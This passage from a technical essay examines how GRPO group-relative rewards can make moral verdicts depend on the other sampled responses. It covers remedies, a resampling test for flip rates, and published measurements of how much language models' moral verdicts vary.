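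Changing the anchors keeps the scale useful as the policy improves, but ranking above the third anchor no longer indicates the same quality as it did earlier in training. The final reward also depends on rank within the group, so if all eight responses land above the highest anchor, the worst still gets −1. For a given list of anchors, the other responses in the group can't reverse the order of two responses in different intervals, but they might reverse two in the same interval, because the judge reads those together. Adding within-group ranks across several reward models would also bring back the Borda reversal.

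### Fixed constants and mean-centring

The last remedy still uses the sizes of the rewards, but the developers divide each reward by a constant that stays the same for every group, so its effective weight no longer depends on the other responses. If the constants are the spreads in the original group, 5 for honesty and 0.5 for welfare, A leads B by 0.56 whether or not the policy generates E. If the developers instead used the spreads from the group that contains E, B would lead A by 0.36 in every group.

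Setting the constants therefore sets an exchange rate, and the values 5 and 0.5 make ten honesty points worth one welfare point. Ecoffet and Lehman show that the choice of scale can change the decision. They add up raw values in the basic trolley problem, first with deontology giving −1 to flipping the switch and then with −10. With five people on the track and equal credences, flipping wins by 1.5 in the first version and loses by 3 in the second. They argue that the two versions express the same deontological preferences and that there is no fact about which scale is right. Variance voting gives the same answer in both versions, and a developer who fixes the constants gives up that advantage.

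Developers can estimate the constants from data, as Ichihara and colleagues did with little loss of performance, but a new prompt has no stored responses to estimate them from. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trains two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, using 64 responses per training prompt from the starting policy. Two runs on the same prompt would then use the same scale. The predictions still reflect that starting policy, and the method assumes rewards follow a bell curve.

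Fayyazi and colleagues' training method partly reduces the dependence. It subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so one extreme response has much less influence on the scale. The batch still comes from the current policy, so the result still depends on that policy.

If the rewards already share a meaningful unit, the developers can add them and subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This preserves the order of any two responses and avoids the distorted updates that standardising can cause. In the running case the rewards have no such unit, and the honesty model would dominate the total. Omitting the division may also reduce performance. In *RankBuffer*'s experiments, Dr. GRPO, which omits it, averaged 45.6 against 53.1 for GRPO. Dr. GRPO also removes an adjustment for response length, so the division may not explain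 the whole gap.

| Remedy | Sampling noise | Policy dependence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | Reduces it | Leaves it | More generation, or fewer prompts per update |
| Merging near-duplicates | Removes the part due to repetition | Removes the part due to repetition | A contestable rule for duplicates; rare advice gains influence |
| Deleting dominated responses, two reward models | Stops Borda reversals | Stops Borda reversals | The heavier model always decides |
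| Deleting dominated responses, three or more | Reduces it at best | Reduces it at best | Reversals remain possible |
| Fixed reference set or quantiles | Removes it, apart from a lasting error in a small set | Replaces the current policy with the reference set | Someone must choose the set; strong responses tie |
| Anchors that change (RankBuffer) | Removes part of it | Removes part of it | More judging; the scale moves during training |
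| Fixed constants | Removes it from the order of two responses | Removes it from the order, unless the constants come from a policy | Someone must set an exchange rate between rewards |
| Adding rewards, then mean-centring | Removes it from the order, not from the sign of an advantage | Removes it from the order, not from the sign of an advantage | Rewards must already share a unit |

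## Testing whether moral verdicts are stable

Each remedy has drawbacks, so it makes sense to first measure how often the other responses in a group change the outcome. A developer can do this by drawing one large sample of responses, scoring it once, and calculating the rest from the stored scores.

### A resampling test

For the uncle's case, the test has five steps:

1. Generate a pool of, say, 2,000 responses, using the same prompt and sampling temperature as in normal use.
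2. Label each response by its verdict: tell him, withhold the truth, or neither.
3. Score each response once with every reward model, one response at a time, and store the scores.
4. Pick two responses with opposite verdicts, such as A and B. Fill the other places in the group at random from the pool, recompute the totals, and do this 400 times.
5. Draw another 400 groups without forcing A and B into them, and record which verdict wins in each.

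Step 4 gives the pair's flip rate, the share of groups in which B ranks above A even though A wins when the two are alone. Ties need a separate count. The reward models must disagree about the chosen pair, since otherwise its order can't change. If the flip rate is f, the pair's order differs between two independent groups with probability 2f(1 − f). At a flip rate of 0.20 this is 0.32, so two runs that both contain A and B would rank them in different orders almost a third of the time.

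Step 4 also shows how often A's advantage changes sign. With a single right-or-wrong reward it never does, because a correct response is above the mean in every mixed group. With graded or combined rewards, the sign can change even if A still ranks above B. The developer should also record A's average advantage over many groups, because that average determines the effect of training. If a response has a small positive advantage in most groups and a large negative one in the rest, its average can be negative, and training then makes that response less likely.

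The labelling in step 2 is easy if the prompt demands a decision. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models state in their own words what they would do in established moral dilemmas, and two language models then classified the answers. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and disagreed only about whether an answer committed to a verdict.

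Open-ended advice is harder to label. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) also gave models stories of everyday dilemmas without asking for a verdict, and 21% of the replies contained none. Two people sorted 100 of the open-ended replies into five verdicts and agreed on only 66%, though the sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies. They agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at fault. Two broad verdicts and a "neither" label are therefore safer than fine categories.

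### When a changed winner is evidence

The winning verdict in step 5 can change from group to group even if the selection rule is menu independent. Suppose 10% of the responses in the pool advise telling the uncle, and the developer uses only the honesty model, which ranks all of those responses above the rest. 43% of groups of eight contain no such response, so another verdict wins in those groups even though the honesty model's ranking hasn't changed.

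A deletion check avoids this problem. For each group, the developer removes one losing response at a time and recounts. The original winner is always present, so any change of winner is a real menu effect. In the original group of four, C wins the Borda count and still wins when A or B is removed, but removing D makes A the winner, as shown earlier. The check needs no further sampling or scoring, and a group of eight takes seven recounts.

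It also helps to run the same 400 groups through a menu-independent rule, such as adding the scores after dividing each by a fixed constant. Under that rule, the winning verdict changes only because different responses were available. If the verdict changes about as often under this rule as under the Borda count, most of the instability comes from which responses were sampled, and switching to a menu-independent rule wouldn't remove it.

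### How many groups, and how many questions

The standard error of a flip rate f estimated from n groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

With 400 groups and a flip rate of 0.20, the standard error is 0.02, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 groups. If none of 400 groups shows a flip, the true rate is probably below about 0.75%.

This error covers only the redrawing of groups from one pool, which is itself a sample of the policy's responses. If 30% of the policy's responses fall between A and B under the welfare model, an estimate of that share from a pool of 2,000 responses has a standard error of one percentage point. Redrawing more groups from the same pool doesn't reduce that error.

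A precise result for one question is also weak evidence about others. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but computed most uncertainty intervals by resampling the dilemmas, and the main analysis had only 18 of them. A developer who wants a flip rate for moral questions in general should likewise treat each question, rather than each group, as one observation, and should add questions once the estimate for each is reasonably steady.

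### Separating scorer noise and policy dependence

Because the scores stay fixed, scorer noise can't cause any of the flips in step 4, but it can still distort the result. If noise raised A's score in step 3, A keeps that advantage in all 400 groups. Scoring the whole pool again and recomputing the totals in the same groups reveals this noise, because only the scorer can change a pair's order when the group is unchanged. Averaging several rounds of scores reduces the error.

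A conventional reward model gives the same text essentially the same score each time, so rescoring matters mainly when a language model does the scoring. Even then, repeating one scoring prompt may reveal only a small part of the instability. Huang had models rate how acceptable an action was, using 24 equivalent question forms that varied the wording, the scale and the scale's direction. In the median configuration, noise between repeats accounted for 9.8% of the variation across forms, and the rest came from the forms themselves. A second round of scoring should therefore reword the instructions as well as repeat them.

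If the scorer scores the whole group at once, the developer has to run it separately on every group, and twice on some groups to measure scorer noise. Disagreement between two runs on the same group is noise, so only greater disagreement across groups is evidence of a group effect.

To test for policy dependence, the developer keeps A, B and their scores, but fills the groups from a pool that another model generated. With 400 groups per pool and flip rates near 0.20, the difference between the two pools' flip rates has a standard error of about 0.03. For a quicker comparison, the developer can rank A and B against each whole pool, which approximates a very large group, and check whether the same response ranks higher both times.

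Pools from different models are likely to contain different mixtures of advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four models on identical cases, and pairs of models gave the same verdict 71% of the time on average. Verdicts also depended on the prompt, so a flip rate measured under one prompt may not hold under another. Retelling a case from another point of view changed 24% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%.

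### How much models' moral verdicts vary

No study in this area measures the kind of flip rate just described, but several measure how often one model gives different verdicts on the same question. That frequency determines how varied a group is likely to be.

The largest collection of everyday cases is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. For a random 200 cases they drew 15 verdicts per model at a temperature of 0.4, and computed the normalised entropy

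$$-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave verdict k. The value is 0 when all 15 agree and 1 when the verdicts are spread evenly. A single dissent among 15 gives 0.15, and an almost even split between two verdicts gives 0.43.

| Model tested | Mean normalised entropy | Cases with three identical verdicts in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.043 | 96.1% |
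| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.055 | 93.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.093 | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.157 | 86.6% |

A model would get GPT-4.1's average if it gave one dissenting verdict on about 28% of cases and none on the rest. It would get close to DeepSeek's average if it gave one on every case.

The variation was uneven. Verdicts in high-entropy cases tended to change when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded the story or added a persuasive remark. To avoid circularity, they measured entropy on 14 of the runs and flips against the remaining one. The correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek (the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). The predicted chance of a flip was 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% at 0.4. Verdicts that blamed no one changed in 54% of comparisons, while verdicts that blamed only the other party changed in 9%. A model's verdicts can therefore look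 stable on average over many questions even if they vary on the contested ones.

Huang tested the repeatability of three newer models at a temperature of 1, with reasoning turned off. The models made forced choices, such as yes or no, on 20 dilemmas, then answered identical prompts again a few days to four weeks later. The answers matched 98.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

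A repeatable answer isn't necessarily a settled verdict. Sonnet 4.5, the most repeatable of the three, also had the largest yes-no bias of the 23 configurations in the study. It tended to answer no both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed the action. The bias was 0.91 on a scale where the maximum is 1.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared quick answers with answers given after explicit reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B each judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. Depending on the model and mode, the yes-or-no verdict varied among the three samples on 0 to 7 scenarios. The ethical framework that a model named as its reason varied more often, on 4 to 22 scenarios. Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini,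 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen.

Part of that stability comes from the settings. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of 0, which is meant to suppress random variation. GRPO training normally uses a much higher temperature, so verdicts may be less stable there. The same caution applies to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results, which used a temperature of 0.4.

Other questions produce much more variety. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare cases ten times each, on five- or seven-point scales. The median share of answers that matched a model's most common one ranged from 63% to 84% across questions. Some of the variation is between neighbouring points on a scale, which may not be a different verdict.

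*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) drew about 100 samples for each prompt version. On the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person to his death would save several others, OpenAI's reasoning models gave utilitarian answers 43–71% of the time on versions that described the scenario. The models without reasoning gave none, with one exception. The paper concludes that single-prompt moral evaluations are unreliable.

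### From varied verdicts to menu effects

These figures describe generated variety, which gives menu effects an opportunity to occur but doesn't show that they do. If every response in a group advises telling the uncle, reordering the group can change which text wins but not the verdict. If a policy gives one of two verdicts with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, the share of groups of size G that contain both is

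$$1 - q^G - (1-q)^G$$

| Chance of the rarer verdict | Three samples | Group of 8 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 63% | 94% | over 99.9% |

So in a study with three samples per question, the verdicts will often be unanimous where those in a training group of 64 would nearly always be mixed.

The same formula gives rough estimates from Huang's figures. If 85.6% is the chance that two answers to the same prompt agree, and all prompts are alike, the rarer answer would have a probability of about 8%, and 48% of groups of eight would contain both answers. For Sonnet 4.5's 98.8%, the rarer answer would have a probability of 0.6%, and 5% of groups would contain both. The 48% and 5% are upper limits, because more groups would be unanimous if the variation were concentrated in a few dilemmas.

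A menu effect on the verdict requires that the sampled verdicts are mixed, that the reward models disagree, and that the other responses are ranked where they can change the result. Entropy alone is therefore not enough to calculate a flip rate, and the rates calculated earlier relied on assumed probabilities.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, offer some evidence that good moral answers resemble one another. They plotted high-scoring responses by meaning for six cases, and the responses to moral problems clustered more tightly than the responses to maths problems. But their scoring checklists reward the considerations a response raises and allow several defensible conclusions, so two responses could be close together on such a plot and still give opposite advice.

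They also trained two small models on moral reasoning with several methods and concluded that FlowRL, a method designed to preserve variety, has no special advantage. DAPO, the GRPO variant that skips uniform groups, beat FlowRL in all eight comparisons, but plain GRPO scored below FlowRL in all eight. The conclusion therefore depends on which reward-maximising method is compared with FlowRL. Each response received one combined score, so the other responses in a group couldn't have reversed the order of any two.

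### What moral training with GRPO has tested

MoralReason, the training experiment by An and Du, avoids the conflict between theories by training a separate model for each one. Each model generated four responses per dilemma. A response scored 3 points for choosing the action the theory favoured, −1 for choosing the other action and −3 for an unclear choice. It also gained 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

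Training used 119 dilemmas on which the three frameworks disagreed, and testing used 50 others. Alignment improved in two models, but the deontological model's alignment peaked halfway through training and then declined. Training toward virtue ethics produced no gain. The reported scores are the best reached on the test dilemmas at any point during training, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

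The points are summed before GRPO standardises the totals, so a response that chooses the favoured action always outranks one that doesn't, whatever else is in the group. The sizes of the advantages still depend on the group. If two responses choose the favoured action and two choose the other, and none uses a listed word, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four choose the favoured action and use zero, one, one and two listed words, the response with none gets −1.41 and the response with two gets +1.41. Once the model's verdicts are uniform, a difference of two listed words therefore has a stronger effect on training than the choice of action did.

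In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, each argument's reward depends on the other arguments in its group. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from a classic novel, all from one assigned ethical framework. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and the training converted the results into a strength for each argument, which served as its reward. From each reward, the training subtracted the average of the other seven, without dividing by the spread.

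On ambiguous dilemmas outside the training set, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. Its judgment didn't improve similarly. It sided with the narrator from both perspectives about as often (45.3% before training and 44.0% after), accepted the user's framing more often, and matched fables to their morals less accurately (53.4%, down from 56.5%).

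The drop to 6.6% concerns the order in which a prompt lists two options. Testing menu independence would require changing the other seven arguments, and there is some reason to expect that this would affect the relative reward of the remaining two. Training counted a tie when the judge's preference reversed with the order of presentation. On human-written arguments, the judge had no consistent preference in 33.5% of pairs before training and 47.3% after it. When two arguments tie, their relative reward depends on how each did against the rest of the group and on a small length penalty.

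No published study appears to have resampled the other responses in a group and checked whether a moral verdict changes. Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday trolley comes closest, but it adds a fixed option to a small grid world instead of resampling text. A direct test could use An and Du's dataset, which contains 171 dilemmas on which their frameworks disagree. Generating 2,000 responses to each dilemma and scoring each response once with two reward models would take about a million model calls, fewer than Huang made.
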